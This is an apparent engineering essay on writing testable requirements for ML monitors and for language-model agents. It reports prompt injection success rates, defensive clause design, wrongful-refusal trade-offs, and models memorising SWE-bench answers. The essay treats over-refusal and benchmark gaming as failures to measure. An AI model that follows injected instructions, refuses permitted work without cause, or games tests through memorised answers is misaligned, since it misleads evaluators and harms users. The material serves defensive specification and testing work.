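> The monitor shall raise an alarm within 1 second in at least 95% of each of these kinds of approach: at night; in visibility below 3 km; with ice or dirt on at least 20% of the lens; to an unpaved runway; and two other kinds that the testers choose and do not disclose. It shall raise an alarm in less than 1% of approaches inside the domain. Within 200 ms of an alarm, the system shall remove the runway outline, show "no runway data" and sound a tone. It shall remain in this state until the monitor has accepted every image for 5 seconds. The system passes if the monitor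 raises the alarm in time in 59 out of 59 approaches of each kind, and in none of 299 approaches inside the domain.

All the figures are invented. A monitor that detects exactly 95% of one kind of input has a 4.8% chance of missing none in 59 approaches. The requirement leaves a gap between 3 km and 5 km because no monitor can reliably tell a visibility of 4.9 km from one of 5.1 km. Between the two limits, the system may answer or withhold, but any answer it gives must still meet the performance limit.

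The permitted delay has to be based on the hazard. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second travels 84 metres in the 1.2 seconds that the clause allows. A longer delay would let the monitor combine several images. Suppose it raises an alarm only if it flags at least three of five successive images as unfamiliar. If it wrongly flags 5% of familiar images and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a given group of five is about 0.12%. If it correctly flags 95% of unfamiliar images, again with independent errors, the chance of an alarm in a group of five unfamiliar images is 99.9%. However, an approach contains about 360 images, so a false alarm could occur in many groups, and the errors are seldom independent.

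The fallback must work without the output that the monitor has rejected. Here the pilots use other instruments or abandon the approach, and the engineers have to show that the pilots can still do so half a kilometre from the runway threshold. SMIRK's fallback is not to brake. That is right if the object is a traffic cone but wrong if it is a pedestrian, so the fallback is acceptable only if an attentive driver can brake instead.

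If a clause prescribes different fallbacks for fog and for a dirty lens, the system needs more than an ordinary detector to choose between them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that detectors separated familiar images well from several kinds of unfamiliar ones, but gave the unfamiliar kinds similar scores. The system would need another signal, such as a sensor on the lens, to tell them apart. Otherwise one fallback has to be safe for every kind of unfamiliar input.

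### Most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs, wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and receives one unfamiliar input in 1,000. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 95 of them;
- 99,900 are familiar, and it flags 4,995 of them;
- it therefore raises 5,090 alarms, of which 95, or 1.9%, are real.

A camera that delivers 10 images a second produces 100,000 in under three hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The clause therefore needs an estimate of how often unfamiliar inputs occur, because the two rates alone don't determine how often the fallback will start unnecessarily.

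Whether 4,995 false alarms are tolerable depends on the fallback. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed food and foreign objects with a prototype sorting machine, whose fallback is to throw the item away. They consider losing 5% of good items typically unacceptable and propose also measuring detectors at a loss of 1%. The next table applies the average results of the best of the 22 detectors they tested to a stream of 100,000 items. Each of the last three columns covers one kind of unfamiliar item and assumes that the stream contains 100 of them.

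| Familiar items rejected | Familiar items lost | Other foods detected | Non-food items detected (glass, stones) | Unrelated photographs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 64 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 1% | 999 | 45 of 100 | 63 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Moving from 5% to 1% saves 3,996 good items but lets through 17 more pieces of glass, stone and similar material. The people doing the hazard analysis have to decide whether this trade-off is acceptable.

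A requirement should spell out these rates in words, because the usual abbreviation, "FPR95", has two opposite meanings, and a supplier could meet a 10% limit under one and fail it under the other. In research on images, it is generally the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for reinforcement learning, it is the share of normal inputs that trigger an alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies.

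### SMIRK's safety cage

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder. One network compresses an image by almost 97%, and a second reconstructs it. Because the monitor learned to reconstruct the training images, it should reproduce similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. It calculates the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, and rejects the object if the result exceeds 0.004. The developers chose this threshold so that the number of rejections roughly equalled the number of outliers in their validation data, rather than deriving it from a permitted rate of false alarms.

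The monitor's input also affects what it can detect. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But a cone or box changed too little of the image for the monitor to reject it. They then gave it only the contents of the detector's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. The final version therefore checks the object rather than the scene, so a requirement to detect fog would need a second monitor.

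The cage doesn't check objects less than 10 metres away, because the autoencoder couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people at that range. At longer range, false alarms are especially serious, because the cage never accepts an object that it has once rejected. If each image had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly rejected, the cage would reject a pedestrian at some point in 3.9% of encounters with 40 images, and SMIRK would then not brake for that person.

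The team tested the cage on five simple shapes. Cylinders appeared in the development data, spheres and cones in the developers' internal test, and cubes and pyramids in the independent verification. The cage rejected every shape in both tests. Like the three human figures, the four new shapes are too few to support a claim about other objects. The team also chose the shapes from what the simulator offered, and a pyramid looks less like a pedestrian than a deer or a pushchair does.

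In the internal test, the cage rejected 20 of 57,877 correctly detected pedestrians within 50 metres, a false alarm rate of 0.03%. The rate was about 90 times as high in the verification, mainly because of the road worker. The internal test had used two figures in casual and business casual clothes, which resembled those in the training data. A false alarm rate is therefore meaningful only if the test includes the rare but permitted inputs that the monitor is most likely to reject.

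### Results for unseen kinds of input

Detectors have improved since 2022, but their results still depend heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors using a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With 5% of familiar images rejected, the best detector for each test set accepted 1.2% of the unfamiliar images in a set of plants, 16.9% in NINCO (a set from which people had removed familiar objects) and 65.0% in the paper's new set.

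The new set has 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation data. Each had the label of one of the 1,000 classes but shows something else, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of model and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepted at least 51% of these images. They also tested models that compare pictures with words. When given the correct names of the 522 unfamiliar classes, the best of these models accepted only 6.0% of the images. Such a model can often recognise an unfamiliar object if someone has named it beforehand, so a requirement can include a list of these names.

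Small differences within one kind of input can also affect how well a model detects it as out-of-distribution. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods, including some on a classifier of skin lesions. Doctors sometimes mark the skin with ink, but the training images had no ink marks. One common method had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most methods performed worse on marks whose colour differed from that of the region the model had learned to examine. If a clause names only "ink marks", a supplier could pass the test by using only red ink.

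In the sorting data, detectors made errors that people wouldn't make. In a task with almonds, the best detector accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts. A ranking isn't a reliable way to choose a detector, because *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes with the domain.

AUROC makes poor results look better than they are. *DUO* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.835 on small images close to the training data, the best among the methods it compares, but a detector with that score still ranks about one in six pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order. In the sorting benchmark, two detectors had almost equal AUROCs for non-food items (0.940 and 0.936), but accepted 19.8% and 32.4% of those items when they rejected 5% of familiar ones. A requirement should therefore limit the rates of accepted unfamiliar inputs and rejected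 familiar inputs at the threshold the product will use.

The acceptance test can also be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The "unfamiliar" class had been in the data used to fit the detector. After the researchers removed that class and retrained, its AUROC was 0.911. Testers need to confirm that the classes they use as unfamiliar inputs are absent from the training data of both the model and the monitor.

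### Why "shall reject all unfamiliar inputs" is not verifiable

According to Cima and colleagues, performance guarantees require inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. But no test can settle whether a system meets a requirement such as "The system shall reject all unfamiliar inputs". Nobody can draw a random sample of all unfamiliar inputs, so success on the kinds that testers thought of doesn't establish how the system will handle the rest. The word "unfamiliar" also has no fixed boundary, and as Anthony and colleagues point out, setting an absolute one in advance would presuppose a perfect detector. A system could also meet the requirement by rejecting everything, and might violate it by detecting the road worker correctly.

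Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a trained classifier measure whether the model is uncertain between its known classes, or whether its internal features are unusual, rather than whether the input is outside the training distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other because the aeroplane shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. In their analysis, larger models, more data and training with examples of unfamiliar inputs did not remove the problem.

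Their criticism is convincing as an argument against relying on one detector for everything. It doesn't make detectors useless, since the best one in the sorting benchmark caught every unrelated photograph. Engineers can replace the unverifiable sentence with several narrower requirements:

- Ordinary software checks every limit of the domain that a sensor can measure, such as speed, ambient light and position.
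- The monitor meets stated detection rates for named kinds of input, and for kinds that the testers keep secret.
- The monitor meets a false alarm limit on a sample that includes rare but permitted inputs.
- The rest of the system limits the harm if the model is wrong and the monitor misses it, for example through a radar check or a speed limit.

Testing with the secret kinds of input shows whether a supplier has merely tuned the monitor to the list. It doesn't prove that the monitor will detect kinds that weren't tested, so the last requirement has to hold without the monitor.

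### Selective prediction

A team can also limit errors directly, without deciding which inputs are unfamiliar. In selective prediction, the model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces the errors among its answers, but it also reduces the share of inputs it answers. The table gives an invented example for 1,000 images inside the domain.

| Confidence needed | Images answered | Wrong answers | Errors among answers |
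|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 18 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 3 | 0.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the model withholds 100 answers, of which 32 would have been wrong and 68 right. A requirement has to limit both withheld answers and errors, because a model that never answers would meet a limit on errors alone. For example: "The model shall answer at least 90% of images inside the domain, and at most 2% of its answers shall be wrong."

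This clause protects well against errors on ordinary difficult images, where the model's confidence tends to be low. It does little against confident errors on rare unfamiliar inputs. If 100 of 100,000 images are unfamiliar and the model answers all of them wrongly, its error rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%. The clause therefore complements the detection clause but can't replace it.

### Conformal prediction

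Conformal prediction gives a set or range of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, engineers keep some labelled cases out of training and use them for calibration. They score each case by the model's error on it, with higher scores for worse predictions. For a model that estimates the distance to a pedestrian, the score can be the size of the error in metres.

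With *n* calibration cases and a required coverage of 1 − α, the rule is to sort the scores and take the one in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 999 cases and 95% coverage, *k* = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the limit is the 950th smallest score. If that is 1.8 metres, the system reports each new distance as the model's estimate plus or minus 1.8 metres.

The rule works because the new case also has a score, though it is still unknown. If the 999 calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. Ignoring ties, it therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the range contains the true distance. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model gets a wide range, so the requirement also needs a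 maximum width.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and over all inputs. With one set of 999 cases, the true coverage will usually lie between about 93.5% and 96.5%. Coverage may also differ between groups. Suppose the range contains the true distance in 97% of cases by day and 77% at night. If 10% of the calibration cases are at night, the average is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. If half the cases in service are at night, coverage falls to 87%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this drop, and the rise in coverage when new cases come from an easier group.

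The guarantee therefore does not apply to out-of-distribution inputs. Such an input comes from a different source than the calibration cases, so its score may not be equally likely to take each position among the calibration scores. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of the exchangeability assumption "all too common" and warns that the resulting prediction sets may not have the intended coverage.

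The same rule can still set the monitor's threshold. If engineers calculate the autoencoder's reconstruction error for 999 familiar inputs and raise an alarm above the 950th smallest, at most 5% of new familiar inputs will cause a false alarm on average. This limit holds if the sample represents the whole domain, including road workers, because the sampled and new familiar inputs are then exchangeable, but it doesn't apply to the detection rate.

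### Repairs and their assumptions

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) surveys several of the many proposed methods for preserving coverage when the data distribution changes. Each method replaces exchangeability with a different assumption.

| Repair | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Calibration cases that are more common in service count more | The ratio between the new and old frequencies |
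| Fixed weights | Recent cases, for example, count more | Weights chosen without looking at the data; some coverage may still be lost |
| Robust methods | The range is wide enough for the worst change of a stated size | A limit on the change |
| Adaptive methods | The range widens after each failure and narrows after each success | The correct answer soon after each prediction |

In the day and night example, each day case would get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each night case a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. This can restore 95% on average, but only because the calibration set contains night cases to weight more heavily.

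An adaptive method could lower its permitted failure rate by 0.95 percentage points after each failure and raise it by 0.05 points after each success. These changes balance when one case in 20 fails, so the long-run failure rate settles at 5%. The method lowers the permitted rate only after a failure, so it gives no protection for the first foggy image.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on new, unlabeled data by treating the model's own answers as correct. They derive a lower limit on coverage from the model's original error and the size of the shift in the data. Their method reduced the loss of coverage on three datasets of small images but produced larger prediction sets. It assumes that the appearance of each known class changes by a bounded amount, so it doesn't apply to an object of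 an unknown class.

A requirement that relies on one of these repairs should state the assumption behind that repair as a condition, such as "night cases make up at most 50% of inputs", and name the measurement that will check it in service.

### Monitoring for drift

Inputs can also change gradually, without any single input looking strange. Counting alarms over a longer period can reveal this drift even when most alarms are false. At the rates in the earlier example, 10,000 independent inputs a week produce about 509 alarms, with a standard deviation of 22. A limit of 575 is three standard deviations above the average, so the weekly count would exceed it by chance about once in 14 years. If unfamiliar inputs rose from 10 to 83 a week, the expected count would reach the limit.

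An increase in alarms shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model has become worse. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested 10 methods that predict a model's accuracy on changed data without labels, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. They worked for some changes, such as artificial image noise, but not for every kind of change that occurs in practice. A drift requirement therefore has to include some labelling:

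> Each week, the operator shall count the alarms among 10,000 inputs drawn at random. If there are more than 575 alarms, the operator shall have 300 new inputs labelled within 5 days and repeat the performance test. Until the model passes, the system shall use the fallback in the conditions where the additional alarms occurred.

The 5-day period, an invented figure, limits how long a degraded model can stay in use after the alarm count exceeds its threshold. Drift that the monitor doesn't detect never triggers this check, so the operator should also label a smaller random sample every month, however few alarms there are.

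## Writing requirements for language models and agents

Unlike a runway detector, which outputs nine numbers, a language model can output any text. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token and usually drawing one at random using those probabilities. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out some of its output as actions, such as sending an email or changing a file. Requirements for language models and agents have the same clauses as those for the detector, but with different content.

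| Clause | Runway detector | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Four surveyed positions | Many acceptable texts, so testers need a grading rule |
| Output properties | Number, type and range of the values | A schema for text that other software reads; a list of permitted actions |
| Tolerance | One result per image | Results that vary between runs on the same input |
| Attack | A changed scene | Also instructions hidden in text that the model reads |
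| Withheld output | "No runway data" | A refusal, which may itself be an error |

### Valid form and false content

If other software reads the output, the requirement should include a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values. For an insurer's assistant that reads repair invoices, the schema could require a total of at least 0, a date, and a currency that is either EUR or USD. Software can check every output against the schema without reading the invoice.

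Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model generates its output. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A finished output always matches the schema, but an output that reaches the length limit may stop in the middle of a field, so the system still needs a check and a fallback.

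Now suppose the invoice is in pounds and each currency code is one token. The model gives GBP a probability of 90%, EUR 6% and USD 4%. The schema forbids GBP, so the software rescales the other two to 60% and 40%. Both answers satisfy the schema, but both are wrong. Like a constraint layer, the rescaling hides the model's preference for a forbidden value. The schema should include a value for "other or not stated", because otherwise it can force the model to invent an answer.

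Checking output against the source can catch some false content. For example, a requirement could make the assistant copy the passage containing each value, and software could confirm that the passage appears in the invoice and includes that value. This would catch an invented total, but would miss a pre-tax total reported as the final one. The requirement should therefore also limit the share of values that are wrong, which testers can measure on invoices with known answers.

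### Success in every run

Unlike a frozen image classifier, a language model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Always choosing the most probable token reduces this variation but may not remove it, because a server can process the same request alongside different requests each time, which can change how its calculations are rounded.

A model that succeeds in 95% of independent trials has only a 66% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). To have a 95% chance of eight straight successes, it would need to succeed in 99.4% of trials. The same model is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight trials, which is useful to know if a person will choose the best of eight drafts but misleading for an agent that pays invoices. Errors compound in the same way over the steps of a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes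 all 20 correctly only 82% of the time, unless it corrects its mistakes.

Trials of the same task are seldom independent. If a model always succeeds on 95% of tasks and never on the rest, it will succeed eight times in a row on 95% of tasks. Testers therefore have to repeat the tasks instead of calculating the result from a single-trial average:

> The assistant shall succeed in all eight runs of a task for more than 90% of tasks. The testers shall draw 300 tasks at random from the intended work and run each one eight times, each time in a new session. The assistant passes if at most 21 tasks have at least one failed run.

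An assistant exactly at this invented limit has about a 5% chance of passing. The 2,400 runs count as 300 cases, just as several images of one pedestrian crossing count as one case.

### Why an attack limit needs a number of attempts

In prompt injection, the model follows instructions that someone other than the user has put in a web page, email or document. As with the misread road signs, repeated attempts make at least one success more likely. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker in Anthropic's testing and describes it as a meaningful risk.

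The actual success rate after 100 attempts could be lower or higher than 63%. If every attempt succeeds in 1% of the test situations and no attempt succeeds in the rest, the rate is still 1% after 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 63%. The rate for one attempt is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for 100, and testers have to measure both.

The next table compares measured rates with the rates that independent attempts would produce. The figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's testing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are from the Opus 5 card of July 2026, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better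 at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect prompt injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
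| Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

In every test, the success rate rose more slowly than it would have if attempts were independent, but it still rose by a factor of 4 to 13. On the benchmark in the last two rows, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, and Muse Spark, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic, had 16.5%. These 15-attempt rates are not comparable with other models' single-attempt rates.

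Attack success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment. In the graphical interface, safeguards around the model lowered the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with safeguards. These results don't show that Opus 4.8 is weaker than Opus 4.6 unless both faced the same attacks.

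A report of zero successful attacks still needs to include the sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that the same attackers would succeed in fewer than 2.3% of such scenarios.

### A clause for an assistant that reads untrusted documents

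The insurer's assistant reads letters from people the insurer has no reason to trust. A full clause could read as follows, with invented figures.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Requests from claims staff about letters, emails and invoices from outside the company |
| Permitted actions | Read the document and the claim that the employee has opened, write a summary, draft a reply and propose a payment. Software outside the model shall block every other action. Nothing shall leave the system until an employee approves it |
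| Injected instructions | In less than 2% of scenarios shall any of 100 attempts make the assistant propose an action, or disclose information in a draft, that the attacker wants and the employee did not request |
| Wrongful refusals | The assistant shall refuse or leave incomplete less than 2% of permitted requests about ordinary documents |
| Required response | Complete the employee's request, point out any instructions in the document addressed to the assistant, and record them. If the software blocks an action, stop and return the task to the employee within 5 seconds |
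| Attack test | Testers independent of the developers, who know every defence, attack 149 scenarios drawn at random from the claims work and adapt after each attempt. The system passes if no attempt succeeds |
| Refusal test | The testers draw 400 ordinary requests at random from a month of work. The system passes if it wrongly refuses at most 3 |
| Retesting | After any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its safeguards |

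The list of permitted actions provides most of the protection, because it is an output property that ordinary software can check every time. The assistant can't send a customer's medical report to a stranger, whatever a letter causes the model to write, because it has no means of sending anything. The hazard analysis still has to allow for the worst remaining outcome, which is that an employee approves a misleading draft or payment proposal without reading it.

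The 2% limit is demanding. On the benchmark in the table, Opus 5 reached 2.0% after 15 attempts. The insurer's test is different and covers the whole system, including the blocked actions, so the benchmark can't predict its result. The benchmark does suggest that the insurer should not rely on the model alone. A system with a true rate of 0.2% would have a 74% chance of passing.

The clause compares the assistant's actions with the employee's request because the simpler rule, "Ignore all instructions in documents", would be wrong. An invoice properly includes an instruction to pay a particular account, and a letter may ask for a reply by Friday. The testers can read proposed payments from a log, but people have to check the drafts for anything they shouldn't disclose.

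Information-flow control gives a stronger guarantee for some actions. Software labels data by origin and blocks specified actions if untrusted data could have influenced them. PYMNTS describes a Microsoft system, FIDES, that uses this approach to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically. The insurer would need an exception for payments, because the account number has to come from the invoice. An employee could confirm the number by phoning the garage.

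### The cost of wrongful refusals

An assistant that refuses every request would pass the attack test, so the refusal limit has to apply to the same version in the same configuration. In the refusal test, a system with a true refusal rate of 2% has about a 4% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.5% has an 86% chance. Random sampling matters because the hardest harmless requests are those that resemble attacks, such as a customer's letter complaining about fraudulent instructions.

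In work at Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) measured the trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. They used a written list of permitted and forbidden content to train separate classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. In a test with 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, the classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. An earlier version had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

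Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the 0.38-point increase in refusals is accurate. A million conversations would then include 100 attacks, and the classifiers would stop about 82 that would otherwise have succeeded. They would also refuse about 3,800 more harmless requests, or nearly 50 for each attack they stopped. That many refusals may be acceptable for preventing help with a chemical weapon but not for preventing rude jokes. The limits on attacks and refusals should therefore come from the same hazard analysis.

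The 2026 system cards show that the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones varies between versions and settings. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal of any recent model, and that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt (the text a developer places before every conversation) improved its handling of harmful requests. In tests of cyber-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more harmless ones. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Such a model needs a separate limit on how often it refuses harmless requests from people flagged by mistake, because an average over all users would hide these refusals.

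### Behaviour documents as requirements

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it describes as a mixture of "background values and explicit, legible rules", and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. These documents are the closest thing the models have to a public requirements specification, but many of the statements in them can't be verified as written. The table paraphrases some from the Model Spec.

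| Statement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| When transforming a text, change only what the user or developer asked to change | Compare the two texts with software; people decide doubtful cases |
| Code for practical use should typically run without syntax errors | Run a syntax checker; replace "typically" with a percentage |
| A refusal should typically be one sentence long | Count the sentences; again, set a percentage |
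| A refusal should never be preachy | Judgement, guided by examples |
| Be rationally optimistic | Judgement, guided by examples |
| Try to prevent imminent harm without overstepping | Judgement, once someone has decided which part has priority |

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a precondition and a postcondition. They used a language model to look for pairs of rules that no response could satisfy together, and confirmed 5 of its 13 reports by hand. One conflict involves the first two statements in the table. A user submits code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and output only code. Correcting the error makes a change the user didn't ask for, but leaving it produces code that won't run. In that case, no model can pass a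 test that requires compliance with both rules. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions.

Studies have found substantial gaps between how models behave and what their developers' documents require. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used each developer's own models to judge whether its models followed its document. Average compliance was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. These models are now old, and Anthropic has since published a new constitution. The study also selected the 20 prompts per statement to produce both compliant and non-compliant answers, so the percentages don't estimate failure rates in everyday use.

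OpenAI's own, more recent evaluation, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), tested 225 clauses with 596 prompts. In one prompt, the developer instructs the model to output only a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the prompts were a random sample, the difference between 89% and 87% would be about one standard deviation and could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking could not easily be explained that way.

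The evaluation averages fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to establish whether a model meets any particular clause. Guo and Wolfe call it a "low-resolution view". They also warn that the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often people make each kind of request, and the prompts are everyday requests with no attacks. To use the Model Spec as a requirement, a developer would have to choose the clauses that matter most, set a limit for each and test each one with hundreds of cases.

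### When a model grades the answers

People can't grade thousands of texts for every new version, so developers often use a language model as the grader. In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer is compliant if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-5 Thinking also had the highest compliance rate, so a second grader from another developer would be a useful check.

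Ahmed and colleagues found a case in which the graders and the wording of a Model Spec statement were both at fault. The statement required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer only generic suggestions and avoid advice that could cause physical injury if it was wrong. The graders marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life, and the low scores made it look as if the models didn't try to prevent harm. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the graders had followed the statement's narrow wording instead of its purpose.

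Grading errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a model violates a clause in 1% of answers, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of compliant answers and misses 20% of violations. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 8 of the 10 violations and about 20 compliant answers, so the measured rate is 2.8%. With *a* as the share of compliant answers that the grader flags and *b* as the share of violations that it misses, testers can correct the rate:

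true rate = (measured rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) = (0.028 − 0.02) / 0.78 ≈ 1%

The correction is sensitive to small errors in *a*. If *a* is really 2.5%, the true rate is about 0.4%, and if it is 1.5%, the true rate is about 1.7%. When violations are rare, it is better to have people check all 28 flagged answers and a random sample of the others.

Guo and Wolfe check their grading rules before using them. For each prompt, they write hypothetical answers, have people label them compliant or non-compliant, and compare the labels with the grader's verdicts. When the two differ, a reviewer determines whether the rule, the grader or the label is wrong. An acceptance test could require this check and set a limit on each kind of grading error.

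### The test set as the specification

Some teams start with a test instead of a written requirement. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines an evaluation-led specification as test data, measures to calculate on that data, and a threshold for each measure. A system meets the specification if every measure is within its threshold. The system includes the code, the model, its prompts and the environment it runs in, so a change to any of them requires a new test.

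With this approach, anyone can run the specification to check whether a model meets it, which isn't possible with a requirement like "be rationally optimistic". But the definition applies only to the chosen test data. A model can meet the specification by memorising the answers or by making the same mistakes as the tests. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show how serious these weaknesses can be.

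SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and writes a correction, and hidden tests decide whether it works. Three engineers had reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, in three groups:

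- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked additional functions. One description covered a single fault, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various problems.

These 82 problems are 16.4% of the set, so a programmer who corrected every fault as described, without guessing the hidden details, might score only 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A requirement of 90% would have favoured models that had memorised the hidden details, and some had. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter it had memorised from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested for memorisation could reproduce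 the original correction or exact details of the description for some problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement flagged 200 problems as broken, and engineers flagged 249. Besides the two main faults of the earlier set, some descriptions were misleading, and some tests were so incomplete that partial fixes passed.

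The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be correct solutions, because an incomplete test also accepts a complete fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

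A test set is safer as evidence that a model meets a written requirement than as a replacement for the requirement, because the team can then see which one is wrong if they disagree. Before using a test, someone should write at least two different correct solutions and a few faulty ones, and confirm that the test accepts the correct ones and rejects the faulty ones. A second correct solution with a different function name would have exposed the fault in the `get_annotation` test.

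### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of authority

An agent also has to stay within the task it was given. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, covers avoiding destructive actions but has no clear evaluation of whether the agent pauses for approval when it should. A published statement about what an agent is allowed to do may therefore have no corresponding test.

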